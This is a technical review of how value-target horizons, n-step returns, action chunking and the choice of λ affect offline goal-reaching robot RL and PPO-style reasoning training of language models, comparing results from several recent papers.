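- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses one-step targets and estimates the value of the better recorded actions, without evaluating actions that are missing from the data.
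- Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns which states the data policy tends to reach later. It does not bootstrap.
- SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with one-step targets and a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

Each learner made 5 million updates to networks with four layers of 1,024 units, and each experiment had four runs. The score is the success rate over five test goals.

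Park and colleagues deliberately made the conditions easy. They gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images and left irrelevant details, such as the arm's position, out of the goal description. They also removed some test goals that might have required generalisation beyond the data. To check that the scripts produced useful data, they trained the same methods on two cubes and on a 16-button puzzle, where performance generally rose with more data.

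That check is weaker for the larger tasks. A 16-button puzzle has 65,536 possible settings, and a 24-button puzzle has about 16.8 million. A billion transitions contain roughly 10 million separate movements such as button presses, so even the largest dataset cannot include every setting of the 24-button puzzle, and learners still have to generalise.

The table gives success rates, in percent, with 100 million transitions. It includes five more methods that shorten the value horizon, the policy horizon or both.

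| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | Neither | 0 | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| CRL | No bootstrapping | 0 | 15 | 2 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | Neither | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| n-step SAC+BC | Value horizon | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Hierarchical flow cloning | Policy horizon | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| Hierarchical IQL (HIQL) | Policy horizon | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
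| SHARSA | Both | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

With ten times more data, a billion transitions in total, the standard methods still scored 0 on the cubes and at most 19% on either puzzle. On the 20-button puzzle, the average success rate of IQL and SAC+BC plateaued near 20% because they reached the easiest of the five goals almost every time and never reached the other four.

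CRL's result in the maze fits the explanation that bootstrapping errors accumulate, since CRL has no chain of bootstrapped estimates. But its success rate had a standard deviation of 39 points across runs, and it did badly on the larger puzzle.

### Larger networks

Because a small network might be unable to represent the values in such long tasks, Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC on the billion-transition datasets with networks up to 35 times larger. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. Larger networks helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell, and none of the networks solved the eight-cube task.

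The researchers also tried transformers, more expressive policies, ten value networks instead of two, and different learning rates. None of these changes helped on all four tasks. Larger batches, weight decay and five times more training each improved results in the maze but not on the other three tasks.

They lowered the learning rate for the largest network but could not run a full search, so a better-tuned large network might still do well. The 591-million-parameter test also covers only SAC+BC. Making the network larger was not by itself a practical remedy for this learner, and n-step targets performed better on three of the tasks with the original small network.

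### Gains from longer targets

The comparison between SAC+BC and n-step SAC+BC best isolates the effect of the value horizon. Both methods learn a single policy without subgoals, using networks of the same size and the same type of loss. The n-step targets span 25 steps on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks.

| Puzzle | Target | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
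| 20 buttons | One-step | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 20 buttons | 25-step | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| 24 buttons | One-step | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 24 buttons | 25-step | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |

The longer targets raised the success rate in the maze from 25% to 82% with 10 million transitions and from 36% to 91% with 100 million. They made no difference on the cubes.

With only 1 million transitions, the longer targets did worse on both puzzles. They may need more data, but the penalty for departing from the recorded actions also differed. Park and colleagues tuned this penalty separately for each method, using the billion-transition datasets. On the puzzles, its weight was 0.3 for the one-step learner and 0.1 for the 25-step learner. A weak penalty is riskier when data are scarce, because the policy can more easily come to favor actions whose values the network has overestimated. The comparison therefore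 varies the penalty as well as $n$, although the different penalty is unlikely to explain a gain of 55 points.

All of these targets include a value estimate at the point where the return is truncated. If the rewards after that point had been counted as zero instead, every action taken more than 25 or 50 steps from the goal would have received the same target, leaving the learner no basis for choosing among them. The gains therefore do not contradict Nidadala and Guthi's argument against dropping those later rewards.

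### Gains from a hierarchy

A hierarchy helped on a different set of tasks. In hierarchical flow cloning, the high-level policy sets the state to reach $n$ steps later as a subgoal, and both levels only imitate the data. This method had a higher success rate than ordinary flow cloning on the eight-cube task (26% versus 0%) and in the maze (27% versus 6%), but gained at most 6 percentage points on the puzzles.

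On the cube task, the hardest in the study, hierarchical cloning reached 27% success with a billion transitions without using a value target. SHARSA, which adds learned values to a similar hierarchy, reached 21%. The results on this task are therefore poor evidence for any particular value target.

HIQL adds a hierarchy to one-step value learning. It scored 76% in the maze, compared with 17% for IQL, but scored lower than IQL on both puzzles. HIQL also learns its values and policies differently from IQL, so the difference in scores is not due to the hierarchy alone.

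### How SHARSA works

Park and colleagues built SHARSA to shorten both horizons with simple parts. Its name refers to SARSA, with a subgoal in place of an action. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a recorded segment of $n$ steps, from $s_t$ to $s_{t+n}$, and a goal $g$.
2. Train a high-level flow policy to predict $s_{t+n}$ from $s_t$ and $g$. This policy learns which states the data tend to reach next on the way to a goal.
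3. Train a low-level flow policy to predict the recorded action $a_t$ from $s_t$ and $s_{t+n}$.
4. Train a high-level value function to score $s_{t+n}$ as a subgoal, with the target

$$Q(s_t,s_{t+n},g)\leftarrow \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^n V(s_{t+n},g)$$

A second network, $V(s_t,g)$, learns the average of $Q$ over the recorded segments.

To act, the agent samples 32 subgoals from the high-level policy and picks the one with the highest $Q$. The low-level policy then chooses an action that leads toward that subgoal. Double SHARSA also samples 32 actions and uses a separate low-level value function to pick one.

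SHARSA's value target contains no maximum, so it estimates how well the data policy would do after reaching a subgoal. SHARSA improves on that policy only when it selects subgoals. This resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that the values of random play are often good enough to rank actions. Replacing SARSA with IQL, which estimates the values of better-than-average behaviour, did not improve performance overall. Selecting subgoals by following the gradient of $Q$ worked worse than sampling, especially on the puzzles, where a button is either on or off, so there is no meaningful direction to follow.

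SHARSA was the only approach with substantial success on all four tasks, but more data did not always help it. On the cubes, its success rate rose from 16% with 10 million transitions to 36% with 100 million, then fell to 21% with a billion. One possible reason is that training always used 5 million updates. At 1,024 examples per update, that covers the 100-million-transition dataset about 51 times but the billion-transition dataset only about five times. The success rates therefore reflect both the greater variety in a larger dataset and less repetition of each example.

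### How good the scripted segments are

Park and colleagues warn that SHARSA and other n-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments of the data. Their data-collection scripts satisfy this assumption unusually well. The manipulation datasets contain about ten movements per 1,000-step recording, so about three quarters of randomly chosen 25-step segments fall within a single movement, such as reaching toward a button.

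Consistency among the recorded actions reduces off-policy bias. If the goal requires a particular button and the first recorded action moves toward it, the next 24 probably do too, as a good policy's actions would. The combination-lock data were even more consistent.

Mistakes also do little harm. If the robot wastes 50 steps, the discounted value of reaching the goal falls by only 5%, and the robot can undo a wrong button press by pressing again. In data from clumsy human operators or a half-trained robot, a segment might start well and end with a dropped object or a fall, which would lower the 50-step target for the first action.

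The scripts include some noise, and the order of movements is random, so the long recordings are far from optimal for any test goal. But Park and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the quality of the segments, so their curves cannot show how quickly the benefit of n-step targets would disappear as the segments get worse.

### Action chunking before and after online practice

A chunked critic should be less sensitive to poor segments, because it does not attribute the effects of later actions to the first one. Li and colleagues tested this on 25 OGBench manipulation tasks in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*. Each agent trained on recorded data for 1 million updates, then in the environment for 1 million steps. The chunked agents, QC and QC-FQL, choose and execute five actions at a time.

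| How the agent chooses actions | Target | Success after offline training | Success after online practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several sampled actions | One-step | 51% | 63% |
| Best of several sampled actions | n-step | 25% | 50% |
| Best of several sampled chunks (QC) | Chunked | 52% | 86% |
| Trained policy network (FQL) | One-step | 37% | 58% |
| Trained policy network (FQL) | n-step | 27% | 57% |
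| Trained policy network for chunks (QC-FQL) | Chunked | 38% | 86% |

Offline, n-step targets lowered the average success rate, whereas they raised it in Park and colleagues' study. Most of the tasks here are shorter, so one-step errors accumulate over fewer steps, but the off-policy bias of n-step targets remains. With two cubes, for example, sampling succeeded 68% of the time with one-step targets, 11% with n-step targets, and 67% with chunked targets. This pattern fits the theory that chunking removes the off-policy bias.

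In offline training, chunking did no better than one-step learning. Its large advantage appeared only during online practice, and much of that advantage may come from exploration. A robot that commits to five actions at a time moves more smoothly and pauses less, and Li and colleagues found that it reached more varied positions early in practice. Because chunking changed both the value target and the exploration, the final scores do not measure the benefit of the chunked target alone.

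Longer chunks eventually stopped helping. On the three-cube tasks, QC-FQL did best with chunks of ten actions. With chunks of 25 it learned faster at first but ended with worse performance, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. A long chunk is hard for the policy to generate, and the robot cannot react until the chunk ends.

### Long chunks for the critic, short chunks for the policy

*Decoupled Q-chunking* addresses this problem by letting the critic score 25 actions while the policy chooses only one or five. Li and colleagues train three value networks. The first, a chunked critic, learns the value of 25 recorded actions. The second, a partial critic, takes only the first one or five actions as input and learns from the chunked critic's scores. High scores usually get extra weight, so the partial critic approximates the value of a good continuation. The third network learns the value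 of a state from the partial critic, again favouring better actions. Its estimate is the bootstrapped value at the end of the chunk. To act, the agent samples 32 short chunks from an imitation policy and executes the one the partial critic scores highest.

The table compares this method with others, using the same data for every method on a given task. Each experiment had ten runs, and the scores are success rates in percent. The datasets contain 100 million transitions for the three-cube and four-cube tasks, 1 billion for the eight-cube and 24-button tasks, 4 million for the maze and 3 million for the 20-button task.

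| Target | Actions chosen at once | Three cubes | Four cubes | Eight cubes | Maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 5-step | 1 | 93 | 27 | 1 | 89 | 93 | 56 |
| 25-step | 1 | 30 | 19 | 9 | 95 | 89 | 91 |
| 5-action chunk | 5 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| 25-action chunk | 25 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 37 |
| 25-step, critic sees 5 actions | 5 | 51 | 53 | 18 | 60 | 95 | 95 |
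| Decoupled, 25-action critic | 1 | 76 | 45 | 10 | 92 | 91 | 83 |
| Decoupled, 25-action critic | 5 | 98 | 92 | 34 | 51 | 96 | 68 |

In the three-cube results, five-step targets nearly doubled the one-step success rate, but 25-step targets reduced it to 30%. A 25-action chunked critic avoided most of that loss, even when the policy chose one action at a time. Off-policy bias is a plausible explanation for the difference, since both 25-step methods used the same data and number of steps per update.

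The decoupled method's lead was largest with four cubes, where it scored 92% against 53% for the best other method in the table, and with eight cubes, where it scored 34% against 18%. With three cubes it was only 5 points ahead of 5-step targets. It did about as well as n-step targets in the maze and on the smaller puzzle. Li and colleagues describe their method as equal or better on every task, but this overstates its performance on the larger, 24-button puzzle, where its best version scored 83%, against 91% for 25-step targets and 95% for 25-step targets with a critic that takes five actions as input.

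The eight-cube result is harder to interpret because of how the method was tuned. For eight cubes and both puzzles, the chosen setting gave high scores no extra weight in the partial critic, so the partial critic learns the plain average of the chunked critic's scores over all recorded continuations. In a table with exact averages, this equals the expected value of an uncorrected 25-step target, including its off-policy bias. In principle, then, the increase from 18% to 34% on eight cubes cannot come from removing that bias. It might come from how the networks learn, for example if the intermediate critic makes the targets less noisy. With three and four cubes, the setting did give high scores extra weight, so the theoretical argument for the method applies.

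No single chunk length was best for every task. Choosing five actions at once helped with the cubes but cut success in the maze from 92% to 51%, probably because a walking robot must react quickly to keep its balance. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the chunk length to the state as a next step. An adaptive method could use long chunks while the arm carries a cube and short ones while the robot balances, but it would need a reliable way to tell when it is safe to commit to several actions.

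### Scores that can be compared across the studies

Only the eight-cube task and the 24-button puzzle use the same billion-transition data in both scaling studies, and even on these SHARSA's scores differed. It reached 21% on the cubes and 71% on the puzzle in Park and colleagues' study, but 34% and 64% when Li and colleagues ran it with larger batches and fewer updates. Li and colleagues list a 25-step horizon for SHARSA on the cubes and a 50-step horizon on the puzzle, whereas Park and colleagues list the reverse. A ten-point difference between methods tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

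The two studies differ much more on the 24-button puzzle, where both trained a learner with 25-step targets and no hierarchy. Park and colleagues' learner scored 36%, and Li and colleagues' scored 91%. The 91% is also remarkable because none of Park and colleagues' methods ever reached the fifth test goal, which limited their averages to 80%.

The two learners differ mainly in how they find good actions. Park and colleagues trained a policy by following the gradient of the value function, while Li and colleagues sampled 32 actions from an imitation policy and chose the best. SHARSA also relies on sampling, so its lead over n-step SAC+BC on this puzzle may come more from sampling than from its hierarchy. The evidence still supports a shorter value horizon, because the one-step learner scored only 19% even with the same sampling method.

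The amount of data required also depended on the learner. Li and colleagues' 5-step learner solved 93% of the 20-button tests with 3 million transitions, while n-step SAC+BC in Park and colleagues' study needed at least 100 million to reach 71%. The datasets differ, so the scores cannot be used to rank the algorithms, but they show that the smaller puzzle does not require a billion transitions.

### A chunked critic as a guide

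*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) keeps the ordinary one-step critic and uses a chunked critic only to stabilize it. The method trains the chunked critic separately, then adds a term to the one-step critic's loss that pulls its estimates toward the chunked ones. The pull is stronger when the chunked estimate is higher. The final policy chooses one action at a time, so it can react after every step.

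Their analysis explains why a small pull may be enough. Suppose each one-step update adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the chunked values differ from the optimal ones by $D$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the pull, the main part of their bound on the squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1+\beta)^2-\gamma^2}+\frac{\beta^2D^2}{(1+\beta-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term is accumulated noise and the second is bias from the chunked critic. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $D^2=50$, one-step learning alone has a bound of about 50, and the chunked critic alone has an error of 50. With $\beta=0.01$, the bound falls to 37.5. A further term depends on the curvature of the update rule and is zero when the rule is linear, as in evaluating a fixed policy. The maximum in Q-learning is not linear, so the calculation is only a guide for Q-learning.

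In a small grid world with noise added to the targets, the one-step critic had large errors far from the goal. The chunked critic improved quickly but kept errors at intermediate states, and the guided critic had the smallest errors. Song and colleagues also report that their method often beat both one-step and chunked learning on long OGBench tasks. The preference for high chunked scores could be a problem in random environments, where a chunk may score highly only because its recorded attempts were lucky.

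### Joining two halves of a route

Longer targets and chunks reduce the number of successive updates only by a fixed factor, so a task twice as long still needs twice as many updates. Park and colleagues ask whether learners could avoid temporal-difference updates, perhaps with methods based on shortest-path algorithms. Divide-and-conquer value learning follows this idea.

Let $V(s,g)=\gamma^{d(s,g)}$, where $d(s,g)$ is the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$. In a deterministic environment, the shortest route through a waypoint $w$ consists of a shortest route to $w$ and another from $w$ to $g$. This gives the update

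$$V(s,g)\leftarrow\max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

Starting from all one-step routes, the learner can combine them into two-step routes, then four-step routes, and so on. Twelve rounds are enough for 4,096 steps, and one more round covers 8,192. The number of successive updates grows with $\log T$ instead of $T$ if the waypoints divide the routes roughly in half. This method requires no fixed $n$. Transitive RL, an algorithm from 2025, limits the search for waypoints to states between the start and the goal in a recorded trajectory.

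Joining halves takes fewer rounds of updates but can still accumulate a large error, because every update adds the errors of two estimates. If each update also adds 0.1 steps of its own error, a 4,096-step route, which contains 4,095 joins, is estimated about 410 steps too high. This is no better than with one-step updates and far worse than with 64-step targets. If each update instead inflates its result by 1%, twelve rounds make the total about 13% too high, while one-step updates without discounting would estimate even a 1,000-step route at about 2 million steps. Whether joining halves helps therefore depends on the kind of error the network makes.

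The method relies on the structure of goal-reaching tasks. Any state can serve as a goal, so the value of getting from $s$ to $w$ is the same kind of quantity as the value of getting from $s$ to $g$, and one network can learn both. An ordinary value function $V(s)$ gives the total future reward from one state, so two such values can't be joined to produce a third. To join values this way, the learner would need to estimate the best reward it could collect between every pair of states, which is a much larger problem.

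Randomness can also make an update through a waypoint underestimate the true value. Suppose chance sends the agent into one of two corridors with equal probability, and both lead to the goal. The agent is certain to arrive, so the true value is 1, ignoring discounting. But the update through a waypoint in either corridor gives 0.5, because the agent enters that corridor only half the time and no fixed waypoint lies on every successful route.

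### Changed objectives and the success rate

A scaling curve shows how often the learned policy succeeds as the dataset grows, but not what the value network has converged to. With a biased target, success improves at first, as more data reduce random errors, and then levels off when only the bias remains. Success can also level off with a correct target if the network is too small or the training too short. Park and colleagues compared learned values with exact ones only in the combination lock, so bootstrapping error is an inferred explanation for the results on the robot tasks, although the comparisons between one-step and longer targets support it.

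The success rate can also hide a change in the objective. The learner's task is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but any arrival within the time limit counts as a success. In the maze, where episodes last up to 4,000 steps, routes of 400 and 800 steps receive the same score, although their discounted values are 0.67 and 0.45. An n-step learner could therefore learn inefficient behavior from the data, prefer the longer route, and lose a third of the value with no change in its success rate, but average arrival times would show the difference.

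A billion transitions from these tasks cannot show whether a shortened target would still rank policies correctly when an early shortcut can cause damage hundreds of steps later. The tasks contain no such shortcuts, and the evaluation does not penalize anything that happens after the robot reaches its goal.

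## Training runs of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at reasoning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and receives a single reward at the end based on whether its answer is right. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the discount factor is usually 1. A value network must therefore use that single reward to learn how likely each partial text is to lead to a right answer. Developers initially kept PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95, which comes from work on Atari games and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

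### What λ = 0.95 does to a reward at the end

With no discounting and one final reward $R$, the λ-return for a state $D$ tokens before the end is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{D-1}R$$

At λ = 0.95, the weight on the final reward halves with about every 14 tokens of distance from it. The weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, at 100 tokens and around $10^{-178}$ at 8,000 tokens. The rest of the weight falls on the value network's estimates, mainly those for the next few dozen tokens.

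When the data are on-policy, lowering λ leaves the fixed point unchanged, whereas lowering the discount factor changes it. Papers on language models often describe a lower λ as a decay of the reward signal, which makes it sound like discounting.

A lower λ makes the fixed point harder to reach. In a table of values, the result of an 8,000-token response takes about 400 rounds of updates to reach the first token at λ = 0.95, and one round at λ = 1. Errors build up over these rounds, as they did in the combination lock. If every round leaves the estimates 0.001 too high, the value at the first token ends up about 0.4 too high at λ = 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.001 too high at λ = 1. The fixed point also moves as the policy changes during training, so the value network may never reach it.

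PPO also uses λ to compute the advantages that update the policy. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on "tracking-value" PPO, describes the two extremes. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is the change in estimated value from before the token to after it. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus the estimated value before the token. The value network is then only a baseline, and its errors make the policy updates noisier without biasing them. At any lower λ, its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction.

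### The collapse in response length

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a severe case of this bias in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics. They used λ = 0.95 throughout and, as is common, started the value network as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell.

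The program that checked the answers ignored length, so the reward could not explain the collapse. Yuan and colleagues traced it to the value network, which began as the reward model. That model had not been trained to score unfinished responses and gave them low scores that rose as the response grew, so the value estimate increased with almost every token. At λ = 0.95, an unjustified rise of 0.001 per token makes a typical advantage about 0.02 too high. The measured advantages were most inflated for early tokens, and Yuan and colleagues argue that this led the policy to favor short responses.

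VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. Before reinforcement learning starts, it freezes the policy and trains the value network on the final rewards of the policy's responses. During training, it uses λ = 1 for the value targets and a lower λ for the advantages that update the policy. The table gives scores in percent, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. GPQA contains science questions, and Codeforces contains programming problems.

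| Method | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without separate λs | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The table is weak evidence about the value target alone. The row without separate λs has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the row with a policy λ of 1.0, which suggests that it used λ = 1 for both the policy and the value network. If so, its value targets were already full returns, and the gap between 29.4 and 41.9 measures the effect of the policy's λ rather than the harm from a short value target. The rise from 5.6 to 29.4 would then combine the benefits of pretraining the value network and of raising both λs. The matching scores could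 also be an accident, since the two rows have different Codeforces scores.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy's advantages can use any value function without additional bias. Their derivation justifies this only for the baseline, the value subtracted for the current state. The formula also contains bootstrapped values of later states, and errors in them bias the update, as in the collapse in response length.

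### A separate λ for the policy

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and let the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

They set $\alpha=0.05$, which makes λ 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.9975 for an 8,000-token one. Their full method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without separate λs and 45 without the length adjustment. They attribute the drop without separate λs to the decay of the reward in the value targets, but do not state which shared λ they used.

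Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, isolated the value target more cleanly. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a success rate of nearly 100%. With a modified form of PPO's limit on policy changes, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. They kept 0.99 as a stress test and fixed the value network one step at a time. Restricting its predictions to the range of possible rewards, 0 to 1, stabilised training. Raising the value λ to 1 while leaving the policy λ at 0.99 then made learning faster and steadier still.

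Before that last change, the value network appeared to predict its targets almost perfectly. In a long response at λ = 0.99, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the network's own estimates for later tokens, which are easy to predict whether or not they are right. A developer who monitors only the fit to bootstrapped targets can therefore fail to notice that the network predicts the final reward badly.

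For the policy, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning. Qi and colleagues got the best compromise from the length-dependent formula with $\alpha=0.4$.

Small differences in λ near 1 matter because they compound over thousands of tokens. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, used λ = 1 for both purposes in their main experiments to keep the policy updates unbiased. In a side experiment on reasoning puzzles, with at most 8,192 tokens for the prompt and response together, they lowered the policy's λ to 0.999888. They chose this value so that the final reward would keep about 40% of its weight at the first token. Training rewards rose clearly with both value networks they tried, although each result averages only two runs. They warn that a coarse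 search can easily miss this range. DeepSeek-R1, whose success made training without a value network popular, reported comparing only 0.95 and 1.0.

More recent agent training also uses a λ close to 1. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method used in training the open model GLM-5.2. SAO sets the value λ to 1 and the policy's $\alpha$ to 1.5, and *Li²SAO* (2026) uses the same settings. The table compares these choices for an 8,000-token response.

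| Source of the policy setting | Policy λ | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, proposed default | 0.95 | $10^{-178}$ |
| Qi and colleagues, stress test | 0.99 | $10^{-35}$ |
| Yue and colleagues, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.9975 | 0.000000002 |
| Qi and colleagues, $\alpha=0.4$ | 0.99969 | 0.08 |
| Venkatraman and colleagues, side experiment | 0.999888 | 0.41 |
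| Hou and colleagues, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.99992 | 0.51 |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | 1 |

The length-dependent formula keeps this weight near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any response length. The policy in VAPO relied almost entirely on estimated values for its early tokens but still scored well, probably because the value network had learned from full outcomes. The usual advice is now to train the value network with λ = 1 and give the policy a λ slightly below 1 that rises with response length. The best $\alpha$ is less certain, since nobody has compared 0.4 and 1.5 across many models and tasks.

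A more accurate value network should make a lower policy λ safer. Venkatraman and colleagues note that with exact values the policy updates are unbiased at any λ. Giving the network information that is not available to the policy, such as the correct answer, can make it more accurate. This raised training rewards in all four of their main comparisons, most in Sudoku, where an ordinary value network almost has to solve the puzzle to estimate the value of a half-filled grid. Those runs used λ = 1, so the gain came from less noisy updates, not better bootstrapping.

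Hou and colleagues tried a remedy similar to a chunked critic. They treated each of an agent's turns as one action, leaving far fewer steps between a decision and the final reward. After 400 training steps, the two versions of this approach scored 85.8% and 87.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 89.8% when each token had a separate value. They suggest that token-level training gives the networks more detailed feedback.

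### Training without a value network

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids bootstrapping. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The final reward counts fully at every token, however long the response is. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, GRPO also saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need a value network, which is usually a full-sized language model.

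The drawback is less precise feedback. If a response contains a clever idea and then an arithmetic mistake, GRPO discourages both equally. A group whose responses are all right or all wrong provides no feedback. The average is also a noisy baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that for a problem the model solves half the time, the baseline has a standard error of 0.19 with groups of eight and 0.13 with groups of 16. If the number of responses in a batch is fixed, doubling the group size also halves the number of problems.

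Groups are especially awkward for agents that use tools, because training on a group cannot start until its slowest attempt ends. By then the policy may have changed, leaving the data partly out of date. Some real environments also allow only one attempt. SAO uses one response per prompt, with a value network as the baseline. With the same batch size of 128 responses and limit on policy changes, SAO scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME and 29.8% on a software repair benchmark, compared with 93.5% and 27.0% for GRPO.

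Batch size affects which method is better. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain this by comparing the direction of an average policy update with the direction that would increase expected reward fastest. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between the two as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in the batch, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the similarity that remains when the noise has averaged out. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but not the bias from wrong value estimates, which lowers $c$. Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=200$, while GRPO has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO's update points in the better direction (0.46 against 0.21). With 10,000 responses, GRPO's does (0.87 against 0.79). The two are equal at about 4,200.

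In the training runs, PPO's lead shrank or disappeared at larger batch sizes. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more responses, GRPO beat PPO with $\alpha=0.1$, which bootstraps heavily, and roughly tied with PPO at $\alpha=0.5$ and $1.5$. On command-line tasks with up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points at 2,048. The command-line results come from only one training run per method at each batch size.

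The value network made training more efficient when computation was scarce. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Hou and colleagues used batches of 128, a size at which Wei and colleagues would expect a value network to help.

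Wei and colleagues' simulated-robot experiments also separate the benefit of a learned baseline from that of bootstrapping. At every batch size, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so light bootstrapping made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, saw a large gain on AIME when they lowered the policy's λ from 1.0 to 0.99. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks, networks and batch sizes all differ, but they make it hard to predict how much lowering the policy's λ will help.

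### Updates from unfinished responses

Even without groups, a single long response can hold up the whole batch. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (T-PPO; Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy learn from responses that are still in progress. It generates text in windows of about 8,000 tokens, while a complete response can have up to 24,000. After each window, the policy trains on the new tokens. New prompts replace the finished responses, and the unfinished ones continue in the next window.

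To calculate advantages for an unfinished response, the method needs a value for the state after the cut. Fan and colleagues assume that one more token would hardly change the value, and set

$$V(s_l)=V(s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the state after the last token. With no reward yet, the last token's advantage is zero. Advantages for earlier tokens depend on how the estimated value changed between them and the cut.

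With the policy's λ of 0.95, an error at the cut affects few tokens, because what happens after the cut has a weight of only about 0.006 for a token 100 positions before it. At λ = 1, every token in the window would get the estimated value at the cut in place of the actual outcome. Fan and colleagues can also leave the last few tokens out of the policy update.

Once a response is finished, the value network trains on its final reward for every token, rather than on these guesses. The policy can therefore use tail estimates learned from complete outcomes, although the estimate for any particular response may still be wrong.

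T-PPO scored 62 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 60 for VAPO, and took 60% less time than ordinary PPO with long responses. These results suggest that the assumption at the cut did little harm to performance on mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with other values at the cut, so the size of the error is unknown. The assumption would be riskier for an agent whose next action could delete a file or submit a final answer, because one token can then change the value greatly.

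### Responses that reach the length limit

Unlike a response that T-PPO pauses, one that reaches the maximum length is never finished. It usually contains no final answer, so most training code gives it the same reward as a wrong answer. The task then becomes answering correctly within the limit, which is the right task if users will face the same limit. But if the limit exists only to save computation during training, this reward can penalise sound reasoning that needed more tokens, much like treating a timeout in a game as a true ending.

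He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, split the resulting objective into two factors:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)\,a(x)\big]$$

For a problem $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model finishes in time and $a(x)$ its accuracy when it does. The average reward is $p(x)a(x)$, so the model can raise it by finishing more often, even if the answers get worse. For example, finishing 60% of the time with 70% accuracy gives an average reward of 0.42, while finishing 90% of the time with 60% accuracy gives 0.54.

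He and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. At first, around 40% of responses hit the limit. Over the next 100 steps, the average reward rose, mainly because fewer responses hit the limit. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same period and began to recover later. Part of the fall may only reflect a change in which responses finished, since harder problems tend to need longer answers.

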